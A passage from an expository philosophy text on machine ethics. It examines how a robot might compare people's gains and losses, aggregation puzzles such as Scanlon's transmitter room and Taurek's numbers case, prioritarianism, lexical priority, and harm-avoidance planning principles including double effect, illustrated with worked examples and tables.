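| 10 and 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

A utilitarian is indifferent between these outcomes, but Harsanyi's sum is higher for the equal one. Ranking outcomes by this sum is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more if it goes to someone worse off. The theorem implies that if it is correct to be cautious about risks to one's own well-being, it is also correct to give priority to the worse off. Utilitarianism follows only if neutrality about these risks is correct.

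Harsanyi never really accepted the distinction between utility and welfare. He accused Sen of a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" for using people's utilities in the sum while refusing to call them welfare. Greaves thinks Harsanyi was right in substance. She argues that words such as "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. Similarly, calling one box "twice the size" of another could refer to height or volume, and nothing about the boxes settles which. On her view, Harsanyi chose one reasonable meaning of "well-being", so he was not confusing utility with some separate quantity.

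Other defenders argue directly for neutrality about risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the premises, together with impartiality, imply that everyone must have the same attitude to risk, and they suggest that neutrality is then the natural choice because it is symmetrical. This argument seems weak, because the implication looks more like a reason to doubt the premises.

Greaves's reply is better, but it helps less once a designer has chosen a measure. If a robot measures well-being in years of healthy life, that quantity is defined without reference to gambles. It is then a real moral question whether five years each for two people is better than ten for one and none for the other, and the theorem alone doesn't answer it.

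### Practical ways to choose the unit

Designers who need to compare people's gains and losses numerically can set a common unit in several ways. In each, they treat something as equally important for everybody, which makes some people's interests count for more than others'.

| Method | What it treats as equal | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Scale each person from worst to best outcome | The gap between a person's worst and best outcomes | People with little at stake |
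| Health measures | A year in good health | People who need health care more than other help |
| Just perceivable changes | The smallest change in happiness a person can notice | People who notice fine differences |
| Money | A pound | Rich people |
| Equal scores by decree | Whatever the designer names, such as a death | People whose losses the designer has listed |

Scaling from worst to best assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. If the choice is between saving Ann's leg and sparing Ben a stubbed toe, the two plans score the same. The result can also depend on options that nobody wants. With only the bicycle and the piano available, each plan scores 1 for one person and 0 for the other, so they tie. Suppose a third plan, Z, gives Ann 0.5 and Ben -0.6 on their original scales. Z becomes Ben's worst outcome and doubles his range, so the bicycle plan rises from 0 to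 0.5 for him and wins by 1.5 to 1. The designer could avoid this by using the best and worst outcomes of a whole life, but would then have to decide what those are.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe two of the methods health economists use. In the time trade-off method, if two years with chronic pain are as good for someone as one year in good health, a year with the pain scores ½. This assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years, so a tenth extra year can't be worth less than the first. The person trade-off method compares a small benefit to many people with a large benefit to one. If ten people with the small benefit would match one person with the large one, the small benefit scores a tenth as much. This method gets its scores by adding up benefits to different people, so the scores can't be used as evidence that adding is right. Neither method helps with the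 bicycle and the piano unless the designer can express them as changes in health.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends a unit that the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in the nineteenth century, the just perceivable increment of happiness. This unit at least measures happiness, which is what a hedonist cares about. But if Ann can distinguish twenty steps between misery and delight and Ben only ten, her delight counts twice as much as his, even though Ben might reasonably say he is just as happy.

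What people would pay is easier to observe than how much they would benefit. Suppose Ann would pay £50 for the repair and Ben £30 for the tuning, but she earns ten times as much as he does. Counting pounds favours Ann, although Ben would give up a larger share of his income. A designer can correct for income, but only by making the comparison that Robbins regarded as a value judgement. Public bodies face the same problem when they assign money values to deaths and injuries.

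Giving everyone equal weight, as Gips's utilitarian robot does, does not settle how to compare their gains and losses. Both totals in the bicycle example gave Ann and Ben a weight of 1, yet they led to opposite choices. The economist Murray Rothbard made this point against Robbins in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, arguing that without a unit of satisfaction it is meaningless to assume that different people's satisfactions are equal. Stipulating equality works only if the rule specifies which things count equally, as the insulin planner's rule does with deaths. That rule is definite, but it implies that a death at 90 is as bad as a death at 20.

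### Pleasure, preferences or objective goods

Designers also have to choose what the common unit measures. Suppose Ann has lost the use of her legs but has adapted and is cheerful, while Ben is healthy but miserable and wants a yacht more than anything. A robot that measures pleasure will try to cheer Ben up, one that measures satisfied preferences may help him get the yacht, and one that measures objective goods, such as health and mobility, will help Ann.

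How easily the robot can compare one person's gain with another's loss depends on whether it measures pleasures, preferences or objective goods. Pleasures are difficult to compare because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, only the person who has a pleasure can experience it. Preferences are easier if the robot measures how close each person comes to getting what she most wants. But then someone who is content with cheap food counts as no better off than someone who is satisfied only with caviar, and a person who has learned to expect little seems to need little. Objective goods avoid much of this, because other people can observe whether Ann can walk. However, someone has to draw up the list of goods and decide how much mobility is worth compared with friendship, possibly against Ann's wishes.

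The researcher Caspar Oesterheld argues for preferences in an essay for the website Reducing Suffering. He doesn't see how to define pleasure for every possible kind of agent without referring to what the agent wants. He also thinks a machine that satisfies preferences escapes the common objection that applying a moral principle literally leads to results nobody wants, because the machine won't bring about such results. But most moral conflicts concern results that some people want and others don't, so the machine must still weigh their preferences.

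Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to define preferences from physics alone. His model world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that change state according to fixed rules. Nothing in it comes with a label such as "person" or "goal". He takes any pattern of cells s and asks how probable it is that s has the utility function u, using Bayes' theorem:

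P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(u) is the prior probability of the goal, which is higher for simpler goals. P(s | u) is the probability that someone who wanted to maximise u would choose to put s there. For example, a thermostat is a good choice for someone who wants a room to stay at 20°C and a poor one for someone who wants it as hot as possible, so the formula would mostly ascribe the first goal to it. P(s) is the overall probability of the pattern. The welfare of s in a world with history h is then

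W(s) = ∑ P(u | s) × u(h)

where the sum runs over all possible utility functions. The total good is the sum of W(s) over every pattern at every moment. Most patterns, such as a random scatter of cells, should get a high probability only for functions that assign the same value to every history, and these make no difference to the choice.

Oesterheld acknowledges that this doesn't solve the problem of units. The functions u and 2u represent the same preferences, but 2u counts for twice as much in the sum. If the formula split all the probability equally between Ben's original numbers and the doubled ones, his gain from the piano would count as 0.9. If it gave all the probability to the doubled numbers, the gain would count as 1.2. Ben's behaviour can't show which is right, since he would act the same way on either scale. The answer depends on the prior, and so on which function is shorter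 to write in some programming language, which has no obvious connection with how much Ben cares about his piano.

The calculation uses a prior that no program can compute exactly, so no computer could carry it out. Oesterheld warns that trivial objects with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that this is hard to check because nobody can compute the result.

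## When does adding up benefits and harms give a troubling answer?

Critics object that the plan with the highest total can be wrong even if the designer's unit compares everyone's gains and losses correctly. They argue that the total leaves out how benefits and harms are divided among people and how the robot causes them.

### Many small harms against one grave harm

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* illustrates the problem with two scores. If an injury is worth -10 and a death -100, ten injuries are as bad as one death. The researchers say this "does not match intuition". A robot using these scores would let one person die to prevent eleven injuries such as broken arms.

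Other scores would lead to similar results. Most consequentialists accept what Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-consequentialist Aggregation*, calls thoroughgoing interpersonal aggregation. On this view, even tiny benefits can together outweigh a large benefit to a few people if enough others receive them.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon invented a well-known counterexample, which Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of people watching a World Cup match. Suppose Jones's pain scores -50 and each viewer's annoyance scores -0.001. If more than 50,000 people are watching, a robot that follows the total will leave him there. The argument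 against the sum runs as follows:

1. If harms add up, enough small ones will exceed any grave one.
2. If the total also decides what to do, then some number of annoyed viewers would justify leaving Jones in pain.
3. No number of annoyed viewers would justify that.
4. So the total should not decide.

Utilitarians can reject the third premise. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, does so for a harder case, in which a vast number of people have mild headaches that will stop only if someone kills an innocent person. He argues that enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to mutilation, and that enough mutilations are worse than one death. It follows that enough headaches are worse than one death. Anyone who disagrees has to reject a step in this argument, for example by holding that one death is worse than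 the severe mutilation of everybody in the universe.

Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that this argument relies on a false assumption. The argument does need more than the claim that any harm can be outweighed by enough of some lesser harm. If severity fell from 100 to 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, halving the distance to 50 each time, the chain would never reach a harm as mild as a headache. But Norcross's chain seems to need only a few steps, so a critic still has to explain which step fails.

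Norcross also argues that most people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many lives in the United States, yet most people don't think the government is obliged to impose one. They accept some deaths for the convenience of many. He considers several ways in which this might differ from killing someone to stop headaches:

| Suggested difference | Norcross's answer |
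|---|---|
| Nobody knows which victims a lower limit would have saved | Killing unknown people is no better than killing known ones |
| The victims took part in electing the government | Many of them didn't vote, and children can't |
| The victims accepted the risks of driving | Some die from air pollution, and some have no other way to reach shops or doctors |
| Nobody kills the victims or intends their deaths | Letting a baby drown in order to deliver a headache cure on time seems wrong too |

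Carlson finds the analogy dubious. One might say that each driver runs a tiny risk for her own convenience, while Jones is certain to suffer for other people's. But Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, points out that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. Many people would run such a risk to relieve a day-long headache, for instance by driving to a chemist's. If five million of these risks are better than five million headaches, then one death is better than five million headaches.

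A theory that does not add up small risks can also give a troubling answer. Steuwer discusses a case by the philosopher Michael Otsuka in which a government can stop a deadly pathogen in two ways. With the first, Bob Johnson will certainly lose a leg. The second exposes forty million Californians to a hazard that will kill exactly one of them. If each Californian can complain only about a one-in-forty-million risk, and the government may not add up these complaints, then it should save Bob's leg and let the Californian die. Steuwer avoids this result if genes already determine who will die, but accepts that saving the leg is permissible if a random process will pick the victim. A robot that adds up expected harm protects the Californians in both cases, as long as a death scores worse than a lost leg.

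Steuwer and Scanlon are contractualists, who hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, examined the principles that contractualists offer in place of adding up benefits and harms. She concluded that many of them do the same adding up under another name, and that the others work only for a few unusual cases at the margins of social life.

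A compromise called limited aggregation adds up smaller harms only if they are serious enough to be relevant to the larger harm. Mann (2026), in *The Relevance View*, defends it with two cases. A million broken fingers can outweigh one broken arm, but a million mild headaches can't outweigh one person's life. Critics reply that nobody can trust an intuition about such vast numbers, and doubt that the view is consistent.

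The doubt about consistency is easy to illustrate. Suppose a death scores -100, a lost leg -10 and a broken leg -1, and that a harm counts against a larger one only if it is at least a tenth as bad. The robot can prevent all but one of three accidents:

| Comparison | Does the smaller harm count? | Less bad accident |
|---|---|---|
| One death (-100) or 20 lost legs (-200) | Yes | One death |
| 20 lost legs (-200) or 300 broken legs (-300) | Yes | 20 lost legs |
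| One death (-100) or 300 broken legs (-300) | No | 300 broken legs |

Whichever accident the robot allows, another would have been less bad, so it has no best plan. Mann argues that supporters of the view can handle choices among three or more options only if they treat moral reasons as "binary contrastive", meaning that a reason favours one option over another specific option. That may be the right account of moral reasons, but a utility function can't express it, because the score it gives an outcome doesn't depend on the alternatives.

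Scanlon used to deal with the transmitter room case by ruling out aggregation. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls this a mistake and bases his answer on relevance instead. He doesn't think relevance depends only on the size of a harm. The viewers' annoyance can't justify leaving Jones in pain, but it is a reason to schedule routine maintenance when few people are watching. Since the annoyance is the same size in both cases, no fixed cut-off for size can capture the difference. He admits that he has no general account of which reasons are relevant, or of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones.

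The simplest numerical remedy is to lower the score for a death. If a death scores -10,000, it takes 1,000 injuries instead of ten to equal one death. This may be enough for a robot that will never deal with more than a few dozen people, but at any finite score, some number of injuries will outweigh a death. A relevance cut-off stops the trade completely, but it creates cycles like the one above and a sudden jump, since a harm of -10 counts in full and one of -9.9 is ignored.

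### Equal totals, unequal shares

A robot has a free afternoon in a house that Dora, Emil and Farah share. Under one plan, all three end the day at 6 on a well-being scale from 0 to 10. Under another, Dora ends at 9, Emil at 8 and Farah at 1. Both plans total 18, so a utilitarian robot ranks them equally.

The philosopher John Rawls thought that utilitarians reach such verdicts because they treat a society like a single person. Dora can sensibly put up with a painful hour at the dentist's to avoid years of toothache, because she gets the benefit as well as the pain. But when Farah suffers so that Dora can gain, nobody gets both, and Dora's gain does not make up for any of Farah's loss. *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'* (Grau, 2010) quotes a 1971 passage in which Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Philosophers call this objection the separateness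 of persons.

A utilitarian can answer that adding the scores assumes that Farah's well-being matters exactly as much as Dora's, not that Dora's gain compensates Farah. A robot that can't help both has to weigh one against the other. The example is also less realistic than it looks, because an hour of help usually does more for someone who can't dress herself than for someone who can. The plan with the highest total will therefore usually give the hour to the person who needs it most. If the totals are equal, the scores already include Farah's misery and any resentment she feels.

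Robert Nozick's 1974 example of a utility monster shows what happens when this tendency to favour people in need fails. An apple gives an ordinary person one unit of pleasure but gives the monster 100, however many it has already eaten. To maximise the total, a robot must give the monster every apple, even if everyone else starves. Derek Parfit replied that we can't really imagine a being whose life is millions of times better than a very good human life, so our reaction to the monster may mislead us. Some philosophers think future machines could come closer to being utility monsters if they turned resources into happiness much more efficiently than people do.

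Prioritarians change the sum itself. They rank outcomes by

V = ∑ g(wᵢ)

where wᵢ is person i's well-being and g is a function that rises more and more slowly as well-being increases, so an extra point adds more to V for someone who has little. If g is the square root, the equal plan wins by 7.35 to 6.83. Scanlon is also inclined to think that the reason to help a person can depend on how badly off she would otherwise be.

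Much depends on how quickly g flattens out. Suppose a robot has 110 apples to divide between the monster and one ordinary person:

| Rule | Apples for the monster | Apples for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 110 | 0 |
| Highest total of square roots, g(w) = √w | 109 | 1 |
| Much stronger priority, g(w) = -1/w | 10 | 100 |
| Best result for whoever is worse off | 2 | 108 |

The square root hardly limits how many apples the monster gets. The last rule, maximin, gives it very few apples, but has a similar problem with a miserable being that gains only a tiny amount from each apple and so remains the worst off. A robot that follows maximin would keep feeding this being until everyone else was nearly as miserable.

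The prioritarian formula prevents the tie between the two plans for the house, but it can lower total well-being. With square roots, the robot would take up to 2.3 points from Dora, who is at 9, to raise Farah from 1 to 2. Even when only Farah is affected, it would choose a certain 4.5 points for her over an even chance of 9 or 1, although the gamble gives her 5 on average. The designer must also set the same zero point on everyone's scale.

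Even then, the formula doesn't really answer Rawls's objection, because gains to some people can still outweigh losses to others. Suppose a plan takes Farah's last point and gives a tenth of a point each to people who are already at 9. The plan raises the plain total if at least 11 people gain, and the total of square roots if at least 61 do.

### Saving five people or one

David will die unless he gets the whole supply of a scarce drug. Five other people each need a fifth of it to survive. Lawlor discusses this case, which comes from a 1977 paper by the philosopher John Taurek, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*. If every life has the same score, saving the five gives the higher total. Taurek denied that we have any duty to save the five and said that he would toss a coin.

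Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, reconstructs one of Taurek's arguments using a choice between saving a stranger's life and saving another stranger's arm. Call them X and Y:

1. If the choice were Y's, he would be morally permitted to save his own arm instead of X's life.
2. What we ought to do must be the same as what Y ought to do.
3. So it can't be true that we ought to save X's life rather than Y's arm.

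Similarly, David could keep the drug if it were his, so a stranger who owns it would be free to give it to David. Parfit questions the second premise. Y may be entitled to care more about his own arm than about a stranger's life, but that doesn't entitle anyone else to put Y's arm first. A robot that hands out medicine has no arm or life at stake, so Y's permission doesn't extend to it.

Taurek also thought that losses to different people don't add up to a larger loss. If the five die, none of them loses more than David would. He thought tossing a coin shows equal concern for everybody because it gives them all the same chance. Parfit thinks equal concern requires saving the five, because if each person's survival has the same weight, saving five people has more weight than saving one. Defenders of Taurek can reply that the coin doesn't favour anyone either, so equality alone doesn't determine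 whom to save. Lawlor takes a middle position, on which numbers matter but aren't always decisive.

Tossing a coin costs lives, and a lottery weighted by the size of the groups costs fewer:

| Method | David's chance of survival | Chance for each of the five | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1.67 |

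Taurek's view also causes trouble for any robot that ranks outcomes by numerical score. Suppose Eve is one of the five. On his view, saving Eve alone should score the same as saving David alone. Saving all five must score higher than saving Eve alone, because it is better for four people and worse for nobody, and Taurek accepts that this makes it better. But then saving the five must also score higher than saving David, which he denies.

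Scanlon has an argument for saving the larger group that doesn't combine several people's losses into one larger loss. David has a strong reason to reject a principle that lets the robot save the five, but one of the five has an equally strong opposing reason that balances his. The other four people's reasons remain, so it would be unreasonable for David to reject the principle. The same matching works for larger groups. If four people are on one rock and three on another, three pairs of opposing reasons cancel out, leaving the reason of one person on the first rock.

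This is a good answer to Taurek, but it works only if everyone stands to lose the same thing. Scanlon says that to compare deaths with cases of paraplegia, one would first have to decide how many cases counterbalance a death. So a designer using his method would still need an exchange rate like the one between injuries and deaths.

To satisfy Taurek, the designer could score each plan by the largest loss that anyone suffers, instead of the total. Saving David and saving the five would then tie, and the robot could toss a coin. But saving Eve alone would also tie with saving Eve and the other four, because David dies either way, so the robot might let four people die for no reason. The designer could prevent this by adding a rule against any plan that is worse for someone and better for nobody. The robot would still toss a coin between David and the five, however, and each toss would lead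 to an average of two more deaths than saving the five.

### Using one person to help others

Grau describes a utilitarian doctor who could kill one healthy but lonely and unhappy person and use the organs to save five patients. If every life has the same value, the killing saves a net four lives. But people have a right not to be killed for the benefit of others, and most of us think violating this right is wrong even when it would save more lives. If we are correct, a plan can be wrong even though it has the highest total.

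Utilitarians often reply that no real doctor could count on saving four lives. The transplants might fail, and if the killing became known, frightened patients would stay away from hospitals. This is a good reason for a robot with imperfect predictions not to attempt such a plan. The reply is less helpful against Grau's main example, the computer VIKI in the 2004 film *I, Robot*. VIKI predicts that humanity will destroy itself and has robots take control by force, which leaves some people seriously harmed. Grau points out that the film gives us no reason to doubt the prediction, yet the audience is clearly meant to side with the humans. A consistent utilitarian would have to side with VIKI or find some harm that the calculation had missed, such as the loss of freedom.

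Grau considers two objections to building utilitarian robots. The first, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is that utilitarianism can require people to set aside the projects and attachments that give their lives meaning. A man who has to check whether morality permits him to save his wife has had "one thought too many". Grau thinks designers can avoid this problem by building robots without such projects or attachments. He suggests that it might even be immoral to give a robot a self with commitments of its own and then require it to sacrifice them.

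The second objection is that any human the robot sacrifices is still a separate person with rights, however engineers design the robot. Grau concludes that robots shouldn't treat humans according to utilitarian principles, and that a utilitarian machine wouldn't be a suitable adviser for people whose actions affect others.

Grau reaches a different conclusion about how robots should treat each other. A future robot might be able to feel pleasure and pain but lack an individual identity. Such robots would be morally similar to many animals, and sacrificing one to help several others would be less objectionable. Grau therefore thinks these robots should apply utilitarian reasoning to one another, and that humans should do the same when dealing with them. A robot with a mind much like ours would need the same protection as a person.

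Grau's argument is strongest when the robot would have to attack or coerce someone. It gives less guidance when the robot can't save everyone and nobody has a right to be saved first. In another scene from the film, a robot rescues the detective Del Spooner, who has a 45% chance of survival, instead of a young girl with an 11% chance. Del thinks the robot should have tried to save her. Grau considers that Del may think the robot undervalued the girl's long future, but finds it more likely that he objects to the calculation itself. Her longer future alone would hardly change the result. If Del has 40 years left, trying to save him gains an expected 0.45 × 40 = 18 years. The girl would need to have about 164 years left for trying to save her to gain as much.

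To stop a robot from killing one person to save others, the designer could make a killing count for more than a death that the robot merely allows. If a killing counts as ten deaths, the robot won't kill one person to save five, but it will kill one to save eleven. Norcross rejects the idea of making a killing worse than any number of deaths that the agent allows. In his example, Jane can stop a bomb from destroying all life on Earth only by shooting Dick. A robot that followed this rule in her place would have to let everyone die, including Dick.

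Even giving killing infinite weight wouldn't rule out every killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory that ranks rights violations as worse than any other harm can still allow one violation to prevent others. If a robot could prevent two murders only by committing one, it would get a better score by committing it. To prevent that, the designer would have to forbid the robot to kill, whatever the outcome, instead of scoring its killings.

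## Can priorities or prohibitions replace the plain sum?

Lexical priority departs less drastically from the plain sum than a flat ban on killing does. It keeps the scores but ranks the values, so no amount of a lower-ranked value can make up for a loss in a higher-ranked one.

### Ranking the values

Kolker and colleagues build lexical priority into their program with "utility classes". The designer sorts the facts that matter into classes and ranks the classes by importance. To compare two outcomes, the program adds up each outcome's scores in the top class, and it moves on to the next class only if those totals are equal. Suppose injuries belong to the top class and property to the second. An outcome in which someone gets a bruise (-1) and the house survives (0) then ranks below one in which nobody is hurt and the house burns down (-1,000). If severe pain is in a higher class than annoyance,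 no number of annoyed television viewers can outweigh Jones's electric shocks.

Grandi and colleagues use ranked yes-or-no values instead of scores. The designer sorts the values into levels, and the program can compare plans at each level in two ways. It can prefer the plan that satisfies more values, and go down a level if the counts are equal. Or it can prefer a plan only if that plan satisfies every value the other one does and at least one more. Suppose "nobody is in danger" and "the robot tells no lies" are both on the top level, and one plan satisfies only the first while another satisfies only the second. Counting gives a tie, so the lower levels decide. Under the second method, the plans are incomparable, whatever the lower levels contain.

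Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Its top value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. Its goals are to reach its destination and to avoid delay. A setting called the morality level determines where these goals rank relative to the values.

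| Situation | Order of priority | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine delivery, far from the theatre | Safety, courtesy, goals | Ask |
| Urgent delivery, far from the theatre | Safety, goals, courtesy | Horn |
| Urgent delivery, next to the theatre | Safety, goals, courtesy | Ask |

When values are ranked in a strict order, choices are easy to explain, because one value or one level of values always decides between two plans. A designer can also let the order change with the circumstances. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) presents a planner that works out a policy for each context and combines them into one that doesn't leave the robot stuck in a loop. The researchers tried it in simulation and on a mobile robot. They acknowledge that the order often comes from experts' subjective judgement.

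*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recommends a similar ranking for language models, in which moral principles in the system's instructions take priority over users' requests. It also warns that such rankings are much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes are uncertain.

### The cost of a top priority

Suppose Rosa's robot ranks her safety above everything else. Crossing the flat to repair the boiler carries a one-in-a-million chance of bumping into her, and staying in its dock carries none. The robot stays in its dock, however much the repair would be worth. If both plans carried some risk, the robot would choose the safer one even if the risks differed only in the sixth decimal place. Two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk, so her comfort would hardly ever affect the choice.

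Lexical priority violates the continuity condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Suppose preventing injury has lexical priority over preventing leaks, and there are three possible outcomes: a sound boiler with no injury, a leaking boiler with no injury, and an injury. Continuity requires some gamble between the first and the third to be exactly as good as the second. No such gamble exists, because any chance of injury makes the gamble worse than the leaking boiler, and removing that chance guarantees a sound boiler, which is better.

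Without continuity, an outcome's utility can be a list of numbers that the agent compares in order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes the form such lists take in Markov decision processes. It finds that the best policies keep many desirable properties of policies for a single reward. A common alternative, which maximises one total while keeping another within a limit, doesn't preserve these properties. So lexical planning has good mathematical properties, but that doesn't make it sensible for Rosa's robot to stay in its dock.

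Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that lexical priority theories end up irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. If a ban on killing applies only when an action is certain to kill, it will hardly ever apply. If it applies at any probability, a robot can't drive a car. If it applies above 1%, two actions that each carry a 0.6% risk are permissible separately, but doing both carries a risk of about 1.2% and is impermissible. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends lexical priority against this kind of criticism and argues that it can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

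An obvious remedy is to treat small differences in risk as ties, but this can create a cycle:

| Plan | Risk of injury | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 1 |
| B | 0.8% | 2 |
| C | 1.6% | 3 |

If the robot ignores differences in risk of less than one percentage point, it prefers B to A and C to B for their comfort, but A to C for its safety. Sorting risks into fixed bands avoids this cycle, but 0.99% and 1.01% may then fall into different bands, and no amount of comfort could make up for the difference.

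Grandi and colleagues use yes-or-no values, which produce many more ties between plans, so the lower levels do affect which plan is chosen. But someone still has to decide how much risk makes a plan "dangerous", so the definition of the value still needs a threshold.

### Rules against causing harm

Lindner and colleagues define several prohibitions for plans, counting any fact with a negative utility as a harm. Under their do-no-harm principle, a plan is permissible if every harm in its final state would remain even if any one or more of the robot's actions were omitted. The program has to check combinations of actions because a harm can have two sufficient causes. If a robot runs two taps and either alone would flood the flat below, omitting one action doesn't prevent the flood, but omitting both does. The principle also forbids the robot to relieve a patient's pain and then bring it back,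 even though the patient ends up no worse off than before.

Doing nothing always passes this test, since an empty plan has no actions to leave out. The test therefore permits the bystander in the trolley problem to let five people die. A stricter version, modelled on Asimov's first law, forbids any harm in the final state that some available plan would have prevented. No plan passes this version in the trolley problem, because both options lead to a death that the other would have prevented. Checking the stricter version is PSPACE-complete, like checking the utilitarian principle, because both require the program to search through all the alternatives.

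A third principle forbids harm only when it is a means to the robot's goal. The program removes the harmful fact from the effects of the plan's actions and checks whether the robot would still achieve its goal. If the man on the side track survived, the tram would still miss the five, so his death is a side effect. If the man on the footbridge didn't end up on the track, the tram would hit the five, so the plan uses his death as a means.

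The principle of double effect combines this test with four others. A plan is permissible if and only if:

1. none of its actions is intrinsically bad;
2. at least one of the facts the robot aims at is good;
3. none of the facts it aims at is bad;
4. no harm is a means to the goal;
5. the utility of the final state is greater than zero.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
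| Utilitarian | Permissible | Permissible |
| No intrinsically bad actions | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Do no harm | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Asimov's first law | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| No harm as a means | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible |

Many people also judge the two cases differently, which counts in favour of double effect. Double effect gives the robot two reasons not to push the man: pushing is bad in itself, and the plan uses his death.

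### Where zero lies

Whether a plan passes the fifth condition can depend on how the designer scores survival and death. Pulling the lever passes because the original model, in the first row below, awards points for survival as well as deducting them for deaths. A designer might reasonably score survival as 0 instead, since nobody gains by staying alive as before. Another might award points for survival and score death as 0.

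| Scores for survival (one man, five men) | Scores for death (one man, five men) | Pull | Do nothing | Double effect on pulling | Do no harm on pulling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 | -1, -5 | 4 | -4 | Permissible | Impermissible |
| 0, 0 | -1, -5 | -1 | -5 | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10 | 2 | Permissible | Permissible |

The utilitarian ranking is the same in all three rows. But in the second row, pulling the lever totals -1 and so fails the fifth condition. It also fails the second, because the goal of keeping the five men alive scores 0 and no longer counts as good. In the third row no fact has a negative utility, so nothing counts as harm under the do-no-harm principle.

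The three scales differ only in their unit and zero. Each total in the second row is half the original minus 3, and each total in the third is the original plus 6. *Measure of Morality* (2025) proves that preferences among gambles don't determine the unit or the zero, so even complete information about the bystander's preferences couldn't show which row is right.

The designer could repair the fifth condition by requiring the plan to score higher than doing nothing. Pulling the lever meets this requirement in every row. The other conditions need a separate list of good and bad facts that doesn't depend on the signs of the scores.

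### Comparing facts without scores

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, compare outcomes without scoring them. They divide the facts in each outcome into positive and negative ones. The designer ranks the facts by preference and can leave some pairs unranked. One decision is better than another only if its positive facts are preferable to the other's positive facts, and its negative facts to the other's negative facts. If neither decision is better, the verdict is "undetermined".

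They offer two criteria for comparing sets of facts. Under "each for one", a set F is preferable to a set G if every fact in F is preferable to at least one fact in G. Under "one for each", F is preferable to G if, for every fact in G, F contains at least one fact preferable to it.

They apply the method to a military drone on its way to destroy a missile launcher aimed at an ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near civilians. The drone can block the missile or continue to the launcher.

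| Decision | Positive facts | Negative facts |
|---|---|---|
| Block the missile | People safe | Drone destroyed, launcher intact, factory threatened |
| Continue | Drone undamaged, launcher destroyed, factory safe | People harmed |

If the designer doesn't rank people against goods, the verdict is undetermined. To avoid this, Bonnemains and colleagues sort facts into "fields" and rank human beings above goods. Blocking the missile is then acceptable on both criteria, and continuing is unacceptable. But this is lexical priority again. They acknowledge that the higher field takes precedence whatever the magnitude of the facts, so preventing a sprained ankle would take priority over saving the factory.

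Another weakness of the method is that an option can lose its favourable verdict by gaining an advantage. The table leaves out the supply shed, which blocking the missile would also save. Suppose the designer adds it and ranks it below the drone, the launcher and the factory. Both criteria now return "undetermined", so blocking loses its favourable verdict. For the first criterion to favour blocking, the safe shed would have to be preferable to one of the benefits of continuing. For the second, one of the losses from blocking would have to be preferable to losing the shed.

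Bonnemains and colleagues also test the doctrine of double effect, which rejects blocking because it saves the people by means of the drone's destruction. They wonder, though, whether we should expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at stake. Whether double effect permits continuing depends on which of the two criteria the designer uses to weigh the harm against the benefits.

### The burning building

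In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (2024), Limarga, Song and colleagues compare five principles in one example. A fire has started on the top floor of an office building with all the employees inside. A robot can evacuate them (E), extinguish the fire (X) or call the fire department (C). The employees will be injured unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the damage grows until it puts out the fire. If the robot uses each action at most once, it has 15 possible plans, five beginning with each action.

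The five principles permit the following plans:

- **Utilitarianism:** those with the best final state among the available plans.
- **Hedonism:** those that end in a better state than the initial one. (The word usually means the view that only pleasure is good.)
- **No new harm:** those that add no harm to the harms present at the start.
- **Remove harm:** those that leave none of the initial harms.
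- **Harm avoidance:** those that leave no harm, old or new.

The last three exempt harms that occur under every available plan. In the table, "EX" means the robot evacuates the employees and then extinguishes the fire.

| What counts | Principle | Permissible plans |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | Utilitarianism | E, EC, EX, ECX, EXC |
| Injuries and fire, on one scale | Utilitarianism | EX, EXC, XE, XEC |
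| Injuries first, then fire | Utilitarianism | EX, EXC |
| Any of the above | Hedonism | None |
| Injuries | No new harm, harm avoidance | E, EC, EX, ECX, EXC |
| Injuries | Remove harm | All |
| Fire | No new harm | All |
| Fire | Remove harm, harm avoidance | X, XC, XE, XCE, XEC |
| Injuries and fire | No new harm | E, EC, EX, ECX, EXC |
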